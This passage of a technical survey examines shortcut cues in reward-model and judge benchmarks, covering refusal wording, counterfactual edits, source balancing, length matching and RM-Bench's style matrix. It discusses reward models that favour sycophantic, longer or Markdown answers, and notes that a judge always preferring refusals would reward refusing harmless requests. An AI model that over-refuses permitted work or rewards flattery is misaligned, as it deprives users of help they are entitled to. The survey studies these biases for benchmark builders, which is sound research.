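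The apology rule in Safety looks much stronger but covers few answers. By the same arithmetic, an answer without an apology still has about a 24% chance of being chosen, almost the same as the base rate, so apologies must be rare. A rule based on the words "cannot", "can't" or "unable" has a lower odds ratio (10.2) and precision (0.67), but it matches nearly half of the chosen answers. Ranking rules by odds ratio alone would put the apology rule first, even though it is less useful.

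The number of rules that passed also overstates the number of separate cues. The Focus list includes "over 300 words" and "over 350 words", along with rules for bullet points and bold text, which tend to occur in the same answers. One rule in Ties checks for the names of the houses in the Harry Potter books. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to annotation noise, but it may come from one or two prompts about the books. Such a pattern will replicate if answers to the same prompt fall on both sides of the split. Keeping all answers to a prompt on the same side, as Brown and colleagues advise for probes, would prevent this.

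Some cues probably come from how the builders made the answers. In Focus, a language model rewrote the original prompts, and the rejected answers respond to the rewritten versions. If the rewritten prompts are more detailed, the rejected answers may be longer. A builder could check this by having the same model paraphrase the original prompt, without changing its meaning, before generating the chosen answer. In Math, the stock phrase may come mainly from one of the eight models that supplied the answers. If that model is usually right, the phrase predicts the label because it identifies the model.

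In Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate rules passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the subset has no surface cues or has cues that their rules can't express. A general cue is less likely in this subset because each prompt has its own constraint and all the answers to a prompt come from the same model. An emoji after every sentence, for example, may decide one item and be irrelevant to the next. But this is the second-smallest subset, with 160 prompts, so the search could have missed a weak association.

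### Whether refusal wording is a shortcut

A judge gets a Safety item right by preferring an answer that declines the request over one that complies. In one example, the user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen answer apologises and explains the health risks, while the three rejected answers give instructions. Refusal wording is therefore close to what the subset is meant to test.

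In a similar case, Ravuru and Srivastava found cues in sentiment data from film reviews, such as the words "terrible" and "excellent". They do not regard these words as a flaw in the data, because reviewers use them to express the sentiment that the task measures. An odds ratio can't distinguish this kind of association from an accidental one.

Whether recognising refusals is a shortcut in the Safety subset depends on what the builder wants the score to show. If it only needs to show that a judge prefers declining when a request should be declined, recognising a refusal is most of the task. Refusal phrases could still mislead the judge, since an answer can begin with "I'm sorry" and then give the dangerous instructions. If the score should show that the judge knows *when* a model should decline, "always prefer the refusal" is a shortcut, because the subset contains no item on which that rule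 fails.

A model that recognised refusals perfectly and always preferred them would score 100% on Safety. The highest Safety score among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list is 96.9%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subsets, so this model would finish 12.5 points above one that guessed on Safety and scored the same on the other five. It would be a poor reward model for training a chatbot, because it would reward refusing harmless requests.

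To fix this, the subset would need harmless requests that sound dangerous, with a helpful answer labelled as chosen and refusals as rejected. If half the items were of that kind, a model that always preferred refusals would score only 50%. Removing refusal words from the chosen answers would not be enough, since the answers would still decline. However, Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request on which people disagree about what a model should do, and borderline requests would bring some of that disagreement back.

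### Testing reliance by editing the answers

Ravuru and Srivastava describe the cues they found in RewardBench 2 as known biases of reward models, but on that benchmark they only searched for cues and did not test any reward models. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires counterfactual pairs, each made of an answer and a copy with the same content but one cue changed.

Their experiments on MNLI show why this step is needed. They first looked at examples that contained a cue but had a label contradicting it, much like the counter-stereotypical slice in the EmoPrefer audit. For all ten cues, both BERT and RoBERTa gave the label associated with the cue more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. This suggests that the models relied on the cues, though the examples could have had something else in common.

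For the counterfactual test, GPT-4o rewrote each example to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences. The rule's code confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without seeing the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of more than three percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

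One cue combined a common verb such as "is", or the word "there", in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. In tests on the same 78 edited examples, removing the cue lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about seven points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). Reliance on the cue therefore depended on the model as well as the dataset, so a builder who tests one judge can't assume the result holds for another.

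A cue can also fail the test because there is too little data. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, combined words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong association does not always lead to reliance. But the test had only 27 usable pairs, and the average fall in probability was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for a general negation cue that passed with 421 pairs.

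A model that relies on a cue is not necessarily making a mistake. In a dataset of online comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. UNMASK classified these words as a spurious cue that the model exploited, although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The test measures how much an edit changes the model's prediction, but a person still has to decide whether the prediction should have changed.

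### Counterfactual pairs for reward models and judges

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to preferences. They varied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 queries per feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

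GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The experiment compared the two rewritten versions, not the first rewrite and the original, because rewriting can also change tone or wording in ways unrelated to the feature. Since both versions were rewritten, some of these side effects should cancel out.

Four reward models and three general-purpose judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from the human one, which they call miscalibration.

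Across the five features, the models preferred the strengthened version in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. The reward models' results varied a great deal by feature:

- They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.
- They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.
- They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about equally often.
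- They chose the more sycophantic version less often than people did.

A high skew is therefore not enough to show a bias, since people may share the preference. Jargon shows that a bias can also exist without a high skew, because the reward models chose it less than half the time but still far more often than people did.

The 39.4% figure is harder to interpret because the human choices are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Votes for a tie may have lowered these figures, but many of the majorities for length and sycophancy were probably decided by a single vote. A model could disagree with such a majority without being wrong. The difference in overall rates for length, 60.1%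 against 33.7%, is stronger evidence, because random errors in individual votes tend to pull the human rate toward 50% and so shrink the gap.

The researchers annotated for vagueness themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. That probably helped agreement, but they also knew what the experiment was about.

### When an edit changes the content too

A counterfactual pair isolates a cue only if the edit changes nothing else, which is often impossible. To test length, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else". In the paper's illustration, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer version adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and that it reduces the stress hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to those details rather than to its length.

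The vagueness pairs differ in content by design. To make an answer less vague, GPT-4o had to choose the most relevant point and explain it in depth, whereas the vague version covers many topics briefly. The format also differs in the published example, where the vague version is a bulleted list with a heading for each point and the specific one is prose. Because the reward models strongly prefer structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

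The structure pairs may also be flawed. In the appendix, the printed instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for sycophancy, under which GPT-4o was to remove language that agrees with the user. This may only be a copying error in the paper, but if GPT-4o received that text, both versions in a pair could have kept their lists.

Rewriting twice cancels changes that happen in any rewrite, but it does not cancel information added along with the extra length, so edits still need their own checks. A program can measure length, lists and other known cues before and after each edit, and discard pairs in which an unintended cue has changed. A person or model that does not know the purpose of the edit can check whether the facts are still the same.

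Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer inspect 100 edits that their automatic checks had accepted, half of them from MNLI. The cue was gone in 98, and 94 kept the correct label. Most failures were small shifts in meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely". When an example contained several cues, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them all at once, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single cue. The same audit would be harder for preference data, because the reviewer would have to judge whether two answers are equally good rather than whether one label still applies.

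### Testing reliance by withholding an input

When a task depends on a particular input, a simpler test is to remove it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Devil Is in the Details* with reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained models on three preference datasets and removed the images during training, testing or both. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset used for training.

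| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The model that never saw an image scored within two points of the ordinary model on all three, so the text alone contains enough information to predict most of the labels. When the model trained with images was tested without them, its accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on average, even though it had been trained to expect them, so it could not have needed the images for most of its choices.

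Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets by length, the text-only models lost a little accuracy but still scored highly. In POVID, the builders made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, which often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to reject answers with irrelevant descriptions without checking those answers against the image.

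Such a rule may not work on data produced by another process. The ordinary models averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two, and one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on another dataset, slightly below chance. Li and colleagues then split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model judged each pair correctly. The ordinary models' accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. The researchers conclude that text shortcuts dominate the models' scores. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because the ordinary and text-only models started from the same weights, trained on the same pairs and would tend to make mistakes on the same test items.

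Good accuracy without an image does not always indicate a shortcut, because some answers contain errors that a reader can spot from the text alone. Replacing each image with one from another item would be a useful further test. The model would still receive the kind of input it was trained on, and if its choices stayed the same, it would be ignoring the image's content.

For a text-only benchmark, researchers can withhold the prompt. Focus is a good candidate for this test because its rejected answers are wrong mainly in responding to a different question. A judge that sees only the four answers should have little basis for choosing among them, so it should score near 25%. If it scores much higher, the answers contain cues to the label, perhaps their length.

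## Choosing which systems' answers to pair

A judge can use the source of an answer as a shortcut only if the two answers in a pair come from different systems and one of those systems wins more often than the other. EmoPrefer met both conditions. A dataset builder can remove the shortcut by taking both answers from the same system or by making each system win equally often. The builder can also leave the pairs as they are and report how well the source predicts the labels.

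### Strong answers against weak ones

The shortcut works perfectly when the builder labels answers by their source. Developers of training data often do this because then nobody has to read the answers. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones. *CodePMP* (2024) labelled a larger model's code as better than a smaller model's. It used two models from the same family because the larger one was then stronger on every ability it compared, whereas models from different families each had their own strengths. That makes the labels more consistent, but a rule that recognises the larger model still gets every pair right.

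Wang and colleagues tested what a language model learns from such pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They kept the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied the sources of the answers. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

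The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but fell slowly with the model's own answers. A linear classifier could also easily tell chosen answers from rejected ones in the GPT-4o data. Yet the models trained on GPT-4o's answers were less safe when the researchers tried to elicit harmful answers. The choice of sources made almost no difference on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

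Wang and colleagues infer from the quick fall in loss that the models learned surface differences instead of safe behaviour. Another possible reason is that a model learns more from answers close to what it would write itself. How the labels were made can't be the whole explanation, because pools of answers from several models were also sorted by a reward model and gave results between those of the two versions.

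Human labels don't follow the source perfectly, but a large quality gap between systems can make the source a good predictor of them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *IsoVRBench* that knowing only which two generators made the videos is enough to predict 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between AI-generated videos. They also built pairs of videos made from the same prompt by a larger and a smaller generator. Nine reward models ranked in the same order on these pairs as on GenAI-Bench, so the GenAI-Bench ranking may show little more than how well each model tells a strong generator from a weak one.

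Other abilities did not follow that ranking. Li and colleagues also cut each video into six segments, shuffled them, and tested whether reward models preferred the original. People chose correctly on every pair they rated. The reward model PickScore scored 89.6% on the pairs from a larger and a smaller generator but 45.0% on the shuffled videos, where the best of the nine reward models reached only 60.8%.

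### Evidence that reward models learn the source

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what reward models pick up from human preference data. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the difference between a model's performance on a pair it trained on and its performance on the same pair when it did not:

CM = average P(chosen better than rejected), pair in the training data − average P(chosen better than rejected), pair held out

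To estimate it, they trained the same reward model, built on the small open language model Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. Suppose a pair's label gets an average probability of 0.9 in the 20 runs with that pair and 0.4 in the five without it. The pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.5. What the model learned from other pairs favoured the wrong answer, so it had to memorise this one. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05, because general patterns already predict its label. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a user's taste from one pair and apply it to a held-out one.

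Verhoeven and colleagues compared two datasets that differ in which models write the answers. In PRISM, the opening turn of a conversation has up to four answers drawn from 21 models, and later turns have two answers from the model that won the opening turn. In Community Alignment, a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes all four answers in every turn. For each dataset, they fitted a small neural network to predict the memorisation scores from features of the pair, and estimated how much each group of features contributed.

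In PRISM, the source contributed most, with an average effect of 0.45, followed by the strength of the user's preference at 0.25 and length and complexity at 0.20. The source also contributed most to predicting the two averages that make up the score. When an answer from a generally well-liked model lost, the reward models did much worse on that pair if they had not trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models learn from the text alone to associate a system's writing habits with users' approval, and memorise the exceptions.

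In Community Alignment, the answers within a turn all come from one source, so the source can't be a cue there. Strength of preference contributed most in this dataset (0.47), followed by information about the user (0.19). The user effect came mainly from people with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so using one source did not remove every trace of how the dataset was built. But a user's background is the same for both answers in a pair, so a judge can't use it to choose between them, as it could with the source.

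These results are correlational, and the two datasets also differ in their users and how those users rated answers. In PRISM, the reward models ranked the 21 systems much as people did, with rank correlations above 0.8, so part of the source effect may reflect real differences in quality. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had five held-out runs, although a smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model produced the same pattern.

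In an appendix to RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues separated the effects of quality and familiarity more cleanly. They had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts, then compared the rankings from reward models built on different language models. Reward models built on the open model Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than those built on Llama or Qwen did, and reward models built on Llama and Qwen likewise favored answers from their own families. Differences in quality can't explain this, because every reward model ranked the same texts. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers grouped the reward models by training data. If one family's answers usually win in a benchmark, reward models built on that family therefore start with a small advantage.

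Fein and colleagues looked for a more general sensitivity to style. For each of ten language models, they calculated how natural an answer was for that model compared with the others:

s_m = log P_m(answer given prompt) / length of the answer in bytes

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

A high Δs_m means that the answer resembles model m's own writing. The researchers correlated this value with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for every reward model they reached 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Squaring these figures suggests that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, and with 4–16% in the strongest cases.

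The method does not hold quality fixed, so some of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality. It also pools scores from different prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not make comparable. Fein and colleagues count this sensitivity among the biases that a simple linear correction inside the reward model will not remove, because style is entangled with content. That is a reason to address the cue when choosing the pairs.

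### Taking both answers from one system

If the same system wrote both answers, recognising the system doesn't help a judge choose between them. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for building pairs this way: a weaker system's mistakes may be too easy to spot, judges can exploit differences in style, and AI judges tend to favour their own writing.

Tan and colleagues started from difficult questions with known answers or, for code, automatic tests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked the results. They kept only the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. The automatic checkers sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its format, which would have let judges use formatting to pick out the answer labelled wrong. So the team had GPT-4o-mini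 also grade each solution regardless of format, and discarded any answer on which it disagreed with the checker. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

The pairs were hard for the judges of the time. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But each judge compared every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score only about 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and chose the same response in both orders would score 50%.

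The main drawback is that the pairs can be unfair to the system that wrote them, because they come from questions that system answers unreliably. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

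Claude leads by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's answers and trails by 9.1 on its own, so the choice of source determines which judge looks better. Some of the change may arise because the two sets cover different questions. Knowledge questions make up 57% of the Claude set and 44% of the GPT-4o set. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by making a set from each of several systems' answers and reporting the scores separately. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) tested its judging method on both JudgeBench sets to check that the method's gains did not depend on one system's style.

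Same-source pairs are not always harder than mixed ones. For the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried taking all four answers to a prompt from one model and drawing them at random from several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. An answer's source may be a weak predictor of its label even in mixed pairs when the label depends on correctness and every system supplies both right and wrong answers.

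How the wrong answers arose mattered more. Reward models were worse at detecting ordinary mistakes than errors that a model had inserted on instruction. An answer written under such an instruction can have a recognisable style, even if the same model wrote the correct answer. For same-source pairing to work, the system should therefore write both answers under the same instructions. Malik and colleagues still used inserted errors in more than half of the Factuality items, because ordinary mistakes alone would have given them too few items.

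The Precise IF subset uses one model per prompt for a different reason. If a weak model obeyed a prompt's constraint and a strong one ignored it, people could reasonably disagree about which answer was better. Answers from the same model are usually similar in quality, so whether they obey the constraint determines which is better.

Li and colleagues extend same-source pairing by making the rejected video from the chosen one, as in their shuffling test. This needs no human label for each pair, only a check that people notice the change. But the original is always the chosen video, so any trace of editing becomes a new cue to the right answer. For example, shuffling creates sudden jumps where the segments meet, and a reward model could detect those jumps without following the order of events.

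Same-source pairs suit a reward model meant for best-of-N sampling or RLHF, because it will usually compare several answers from one system. These pairs need a checker or a careful annotator, and they don't show whether a judge can compare different systems fairly. A dataset can also contain both kinds of pair. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes training data with answers from many models for variety, plus harder pairs in which Nvidia's best model wrote both answers.

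### Keeping natural pairs and reporting the source

A judge that will rank different systems needs to be tested on answers from different systems. The benchmark's builder can keep such pairs in their natural proportions if the results show how much the source of the answers contributes to the scores. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each pairing of sources.

Suppose annotators prefer system A's answer to system B's in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge is right on 63 of A's 70 wins (90%) and 12 of B's 30 wins (40%), for an overall accuracy of 75%. The source prior, which always picks A, scores 70%. The judge picked A in 81 pairs, compared with 70 for the annotators, so it favours A more than they do. Readers can see this from the two separate accuracies but not from the overall 75%.

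Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, made a similar comparison using ratings from Chatbot Arena. The site gives each system an Elo rating, from which one can calculate how often people should prefer it to another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. Zhu and colleagues compared these expected win rates with the ones that reward models produced on 805 prompts. Several reward models strongly overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which had itself gone through preference training, and sometimes placed it above much higher-rated systems.

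To correct this, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to that system's scores so that its average win rate against GPT-4o-mini matched the expected one. They relabelled 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and trained the reward models further. The most biased of the five models improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on RM-Bench's chat questions, compared with 68.9% after training on unadjusted labels. The least biased model did not improve overall. The method relies on Arena ratings as the standard, which may reflect people's own taste for certain styles. If a benchmark has its own human labels, the builder can compare the judge's win rates with the annotators' instead of using outside ratings.

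If the benchmark comes with training data, Verhoeven and colleagues suggest reserving some systems for the test. A judge can't have learned the win rate of a system that was absent from training, though it may still prefer that system's answers if they resemble those of a system that often won in training.

Another check is to rewrite every answer with one model, which makes their style more uniform. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted after rewriting with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Such a result makes it less likely that the reward models relied on wording, but a rewrite that preserves meaning can leave length and structure largely unchanged.

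### Balancing the winners

Source-balanced pairing evens out the wins between two systems. In the example, the builder can discard 40 of A's 70 wins at random, which leaves 60 pairs, with 30 wins for each system. Always picking A is then right half the time, so the source prior falls from 70% to 50%.

Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding any data. Each of A's wins gets a weight of 50/70, or 0.71, and each of B's wins gets a weight of 50/30, or 1.67, so each side has a total weight of 50. The weighted accuracy is then the average of the accuracies on the two groups. The source prior scores 100% on A's wins and 0% on B's, which averages to 50%. The judge in the example scores 90% and 40%, which averages to 65%. Its score falls by 10 points, but its lead over the source prior grows from 5 points to 15.

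Unequal weights make the score less precise, as if the benchmark were smaller. If a judge has the same accuracy p on both groups, the variance of the balanced score is

¼ × (p(1 − p)/70 + p(1 − p)/30) = p(1 − p)/84

This is the variance of an ordinary accuracy measured on 84 pairs. In general, if the stronger source wins a share w of n pairs, reweighting leaves an effective sample of 4w(1 − w)n pairs, and discarding leaves 2(1 − w)n. The table gives both for 100 original pairs.

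| Wins for the stronger source | Pairs left after discarding | Effective sample after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 96 |
| 70 | 60 | 84 |
| 80 | 40 | 64 |
| 90 | 20 | 36 |

Reweighting pairs is more efficient than removing some at random, and the result doesn't depend on a random draw. But anyone who downloads the benchmark and computes unweighted accuracy undoes the balance, so a public benchmark may be safer with a smaller set of equally weighted pairs.

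Neither method can help if one source always wins. The builder then has to drop that pairing or collect more answers. Collecting more answers also avoids a small test set, but it requires more labelling. At B's 30% win rate, the builder would have to label about 167 pairs to get 50 wins for B, and would use only 100 of those pairs. That may be affordable with an automatic checker but expensive with human annotators.

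The balance has to hold within each pairing of sources, not just across the whole benchmark. Suppose system A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the benchmark has the same number of pairs for each matchup. Every system wins half its pairs, so the source prior doesn't help predict the labels, but anyone who knows which system wrote each answer can predict every label. To detect this, a probe needs a feature for each pairing, not just each source.

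The same problem can arise within a single pairing. If A wins on mathematics and B wins on creative writing, they may have equal total wins, but the source still predicts the label within each subject. Also balancing by subject solves this but makes the groups small. Seven sources form 21 pairings, so 1,625 answer pairs would give about 77 per pairing, or about 15 in each of five subjects.

After balancing, the benchmark can still compare judges, but it no longer shows which source is better, because the builder has set the win rate between each pair of sources to 50%. The documentation should therefore keep the original win counts. The new proportions also differ from those a judge would encounter in use, and balancing gives more weight to B's wins, including any that were labelled wrongly.

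Balancing the sources can leave other cues in place. Suppose A and B each win 30 of the 60 pairs left after discarding, and the winning answer is the longer one in 24 of each system's wins. The source prior scores 50%, but always picking the longer answer scores 80%. Same-source pairs have this weakness too, and RM-Bench needed separate controls for length and formatting even though both answers usually came from one model. The builder has to rerun the length probe on the finished set, whichever pairing they choose.

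## Controlling length and formatting

If a length probe still does well after the sources are balanced, the builder can keep only pairs whose answers are about equally long, or rewrite every answer in several lengths and formats. Length matching can remove most of the pairs, though it leaves the remaining answers as written. Rewriting keeps every prompt, but it can change what the answers say.

### Keeping pairs of similar length

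Yang and colleagues made a length-matched slice of EmoPrefer by keeping only pairs in which the shorter description had less than 15% fewer characters than the longer one. Only 310 of the 1,625 pairs (19%) qualified, so scores on the slice are much less precise. The combined probe's 95% interval is about 11 points wide on the slice, compared with 5 points on the full set.

At that rate, a builder who wants 1,625 matched pairs has to start with about 8,500. The extra cost can still be small, because the rule doesn't depend on the labels. Filtering after labelling would waste four labels in five, but the builder can generate the answers, filter the pairs by length and then pay annotators only for those that remain.

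The pairs that remain after filtering may not be typical. Prompts that call for a single fact tend to get answers of similar length from every system, and two systems that usually write answers of similar length will supply more matched pairs than a terse system and a wordy one. The builder should therefore compare the mix of prompts and sources before and after filtering. If one system always writes far more than the other, as in EmoPrefer's first release, almost no pairs pass the filter.

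Balancing the lengths keeps more of the data. Bu and colleagues did this for training data. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and made the longer answer win as often as it lost in each group. If the longer answer won 60 of 100 pairs in a group, discarding 20 of those wins would balance it. In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). If every group had that imbalance, balancing would keep 74–88% of the pairs.

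Balancing requires labels for all the pairs, and the resulting scores also reflect how well a judge resists the length cue. A judge that favours long answers can make little use of that preference when the answers in a pair are matched in length, but in a balanced set the preference helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half.

Neither method controls formatting. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the chosen answer often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that this favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. A short program could give every final result the same format without changing the reasoning.

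### How RM-Bench rewrites its answers

RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, varies length and formatting together. GPT-4o wrote most of its answers, both chosen and rejected. GPT-4o writes long answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, by default, so the original answers served as the Markdown versions. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown without changing the content to get a detailed plain version. GPT-4o then summarised that version to produce a concise one.

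Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected answers. The table gives their average lengths in tokens, with the chosen answer first.

| Domain | Prompts | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Math | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

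Pairing every chosen version with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 for the 1,327 prompts. This takes only four rewrites per prompt, and prompts whose answers differ in length can stay in the dataset.

The nine comparisons share the same six answers, so they provide less information than nine independent comparisons would. For a reward model with 70% accuracy on the three same-style comparisons in Chat, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points if the comparisons were independent and about 8 if all three always had the same result. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole prompts.

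### Working through one matrix

Suppose a reward model scores the three chosen answers to a prompt 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1, from concise to Markdown, and the three rejected answers 1.8, 2.5 and 2.9, in the same order. These invented scores produce the following matrix.

| | Rejected, concise (1.8) | Rejected, detailed (2.5) | Rejected, Markdown (2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, concise (2.0) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
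| Chosen, detailed (2.6) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Chosen, Markdown (3.1) | Right | Right | Right |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy is the average of the three above it, where the rejected answer does. This reward model scores 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 0% on Hard, or 67% overall. It scores the better answer higher whenever the styles match, but only by 0.1 or 0.2 points. It also adds 0.6 or 0.7 points for detail and another 0.4 or 0.5 for Markdown, so the rejected answer scores higher in every Hard comparison.

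Over many prompts, each cell is the share of them for which that comparison is correct. The overall score gives the four domains equal weight, so a Chat prompt counts about four times as much as a Math prompt.

A judge that always picked the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing every time, so a preference for elaborate answers can't raise the overall score by itself.

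The scoring code that Liu and colleagues published counts a comparison as right only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher than the rejected one. A judge that gives whole-number scores out of ten will often produce ties, which are all counted as wrong.

A reward model can have low Hard accuracy because it gives a large bonus for style or because it scores the better content only slightly higher. A style bonus of 0.5 points reverses a content lead of 0.2 points but not a lead of 2. Hard accuracy therefore also falls when errors are difficult to spot, even if the model's bonus for Markdown stays the same. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is a more direct sign of style bias, and Normal accuracy shows how well the model judges content when the styles match.

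### Scores since 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 70.1%, of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. Its accuracy on Hard was only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and was lower still in Math (28.4%) and Code (30.7%). The model scored 89.0% on Easy, so it was not guessing on Hard; its preference for elaborate answers cancelled out its judgement of their content.

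| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
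| Same Llama model, 40M version | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Newer models have surpassed these 2024 results. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a reward model with eight billion parameters scored 93.5% on Hard. They had collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and used human annotators, language models and earlier reward models to check and filter them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that compared the two answers directly, scored 80.2% on Hard and 85.3% overall. With leading scores this high, RM-Bench leaves little room to rank the best reward models.

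Other reward models still have the bias. The Qwen3 and Llama models in the table have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 26 million curated pairs, but their Hard scores are 16 points apart. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used an older public dataset to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, and it scored 42.4% on Hard.

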